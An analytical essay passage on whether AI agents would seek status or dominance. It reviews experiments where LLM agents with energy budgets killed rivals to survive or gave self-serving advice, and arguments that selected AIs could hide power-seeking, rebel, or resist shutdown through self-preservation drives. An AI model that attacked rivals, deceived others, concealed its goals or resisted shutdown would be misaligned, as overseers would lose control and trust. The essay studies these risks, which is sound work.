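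Of the costs of high rank, constant challenge depends least on having a body. Chief executives lived longer when the law protected them from takeovers. An artificial agent would be spared the physical harm of insecurity, but it would still have to watch its rivals and respond to them. Copies of the agent could become new, evenly matched rivals if each wanted admiration for itself. Approval Reward would make losing face unpleasant for such an agent, but that could as easily drive it to compete harder as to withdraw.

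A cost can limit competition by removing the competitor, by changing its choices, or by changing what later generations inherit. Removal applies most easily to software, since a shutdown or an empty account stops an agent regardless of its goals. A cost can change an agent's choices only if the agent expects it and prefers to avoid it. The effect on later generations depends on who chooses which agents to copy.

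### Experiments with an energy budget

Two recent experiments gave AI agents an artificial energy supply and switched them off when it ran out. Both used large language models, which learn from text and are not brain-like in Byrnes's sense. Neither experiment gave the agents a status drive, but both show how agents without bodies respond to a limited energy supply.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. An agent died when its energy reached zero. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy.

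| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One of the five peaceful models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 per cent of trials. The published averages imply only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked five times under the ordinary instructions and once in the "game". If the wording had no effect, a difference that large would still arise about 8 per cent of the time. These models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

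In this test the energy budget gave agents a reason to attack, because killing a rival was the only way to get more energy. A budget restrains competition only if competing uses more energy than it brings in. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always obeyed when the path was safe. When the path crossed deadly poison, four obeyed in only a third of trials, while three still always obeyed. The prospect of "death" changed some agents' choices even though they had no body to protect. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up this caution from human writing.

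*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) placed five small models in a simulation where thinking used energy. Over 30 simulated days, the models earned energy by answering exam questions. Each call to a model used 0.015 × T × √S units, where T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it generated and S is its size in billions of parameters. Generating 2,000 tokens therefore used 60 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and 90 units for a 9-billion-parameter model. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward.

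The larger models used more energy than they gained, even when the researchers removed the energy penalty for size, so they must also have been generating more text. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest stayed active throughout every run of the basic version. Greater size was a handicap here, but it is different from high rank, and none of these agents could use a high position to get a bigger energy budget.

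An agent that ran out of energy could be revived if another agent donated some. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, agents did revive one another, and sometimes ran out themselves as a result. When they competed, they rarely chose open sabotage, even in a version where they had to give up little to do it, but some gave the others self-serving advice. For an agent with generous companions, running out of energy was a temporary setback, roughly as shutdown would be for an agent with a backup.

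Language models can also form a hierarchy without competing for rank or making any effort to keep it. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, paired two copies of a small OpenAI model and labelled one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee. The junior deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent. When the models differed in ability, the weaker one deferred in 78 per cent of trials whatever its label. The result shows that the models respond to rank, but not that they have a status drive.

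### Would AI want dominance at all?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would not seek dominance. In their view, humans want dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and AI has no such history. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks replied in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI too. It requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive or multiply more than others, and that descendants resemble their predecessors. AI systems meet all three conditions when companies copy successful models and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects this to produce selfish AIs that seek dominance.

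Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but not that it will become selfish, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs also meet them, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. AI is similarly domesticated for now, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might choose the most lethal AI. The danger that Hendrycks describes would arise if AIs went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

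Feral AIs that spent computing time on contests over status would leave fewer copies of themselves, unless the status brought in more computing time than the contests used. Selection could therefore weaken or strengthen the status drive in later generations, as it can in animals.

An AI that already wanted power might hide this from the people selecting AIs. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks, but not for an AGI with drives copied from humans, because its desire for status would be there from the start, taken from a brain shaped by natural selection. Zador and LeCun's argument fails in this case for the same reason.

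Markets might select for the wrong traits even while people stay in charge. Byrnes expects competitive pressure to replace generous AGIs with ruthless, selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic, because companies and customers can foresee some consequences of their choices and usually do not want a product that seeks power over them. But developers may find it harder to keep track of what they are choosing if software writes agents' goals. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system that does this inside simulations. It warns that outside simulations such a system could produce unintended goals and weaken human oversight, and it recommends that a person approve any agent before its release.

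Boudry and Friederich set aside a different reason to expect AIs to seek power, which is that money and influence are useful for almost any goal. Byrnes makes a similar point, that leaders get their own way. An agent that seeks power only for this reason should stop competing once the contest would hurt its other goals more than the power would help them. An agent that values status for its own sake would compete for longer.

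### Designing limits

If a machine lacks the limits that a body imposes, its designers could try to build in others, the simplest being a dislike of effort. MacAskill and Thornley note that people tend to work less hard for an extra dollar once they are rich, because they dislike the effort. They think developers can probably train AIs not to dislike it, so that an AI works equally hard for an extra dollar whether it has $10 or $1,000. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, but the same training could make an AI compete tirelessly for status.

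MacAskill and Thornley would instead limit risk-taking by training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In their main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing vast wealth by rebelling and would otherwise end up with nothing. Its expected utility from rebelling is about 0.5. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised. Cooperation is better when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which requires a payment of only about $394. MacAskill and Thornley suggest that similar caution is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. If so, human ambition is restrained partly by a preference that software could share.

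The method fails if an AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of payment. Byrnes objects that it also requires people to control the AI's income, since an AI that already earned money from 100 independent sources would have no special reason to care about their offer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out that developers can afford to train only on small gambles, so the caution would have to carry over to astronomically large ones. A status drive adds a further problem, because an agent that could win admiration by persuasion, without spending anything, might be reckless about its standing even if it was careful with money.

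Another approach is to build machines that must regulate their own internal states, as animals regulate temperature and blood sugar. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed doing this with robots made of soft materials. They argued that such machines might develop an equivalent of feelings, and with it a reason to care about what they do. A robot like this could be damaged or run short of energy, so it would face some of the costs that software avoids.

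An agent could also regulate status itself. Suppose its reward is −(A − 10)², where A is the amount of admiration it receives. It does best at 10 and loses 4 points at either 8 or 12. Unlike an agent whose reward always rises with admiration, it has no reason to seek more once it reaches 10. It might still seek power over its admirers to keep the supply from falling.

Needs of this kind could make shutdown harder. Man and Damasio want their machines to have self-preservation as an overarching goal, which would make the threat of shutdown a stronger deterrent but also give the machines a reason to resist it. Some later work, such as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), keeps the idea of balance but replaces bodily needs with task objectives. In that paper, an agent corrects itself when it drifts from its goal, and revises its description of the goal if the corrections keep failing. This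 might keep an agent on task, but it would limit competition for status only if the task specified how much status was enough.
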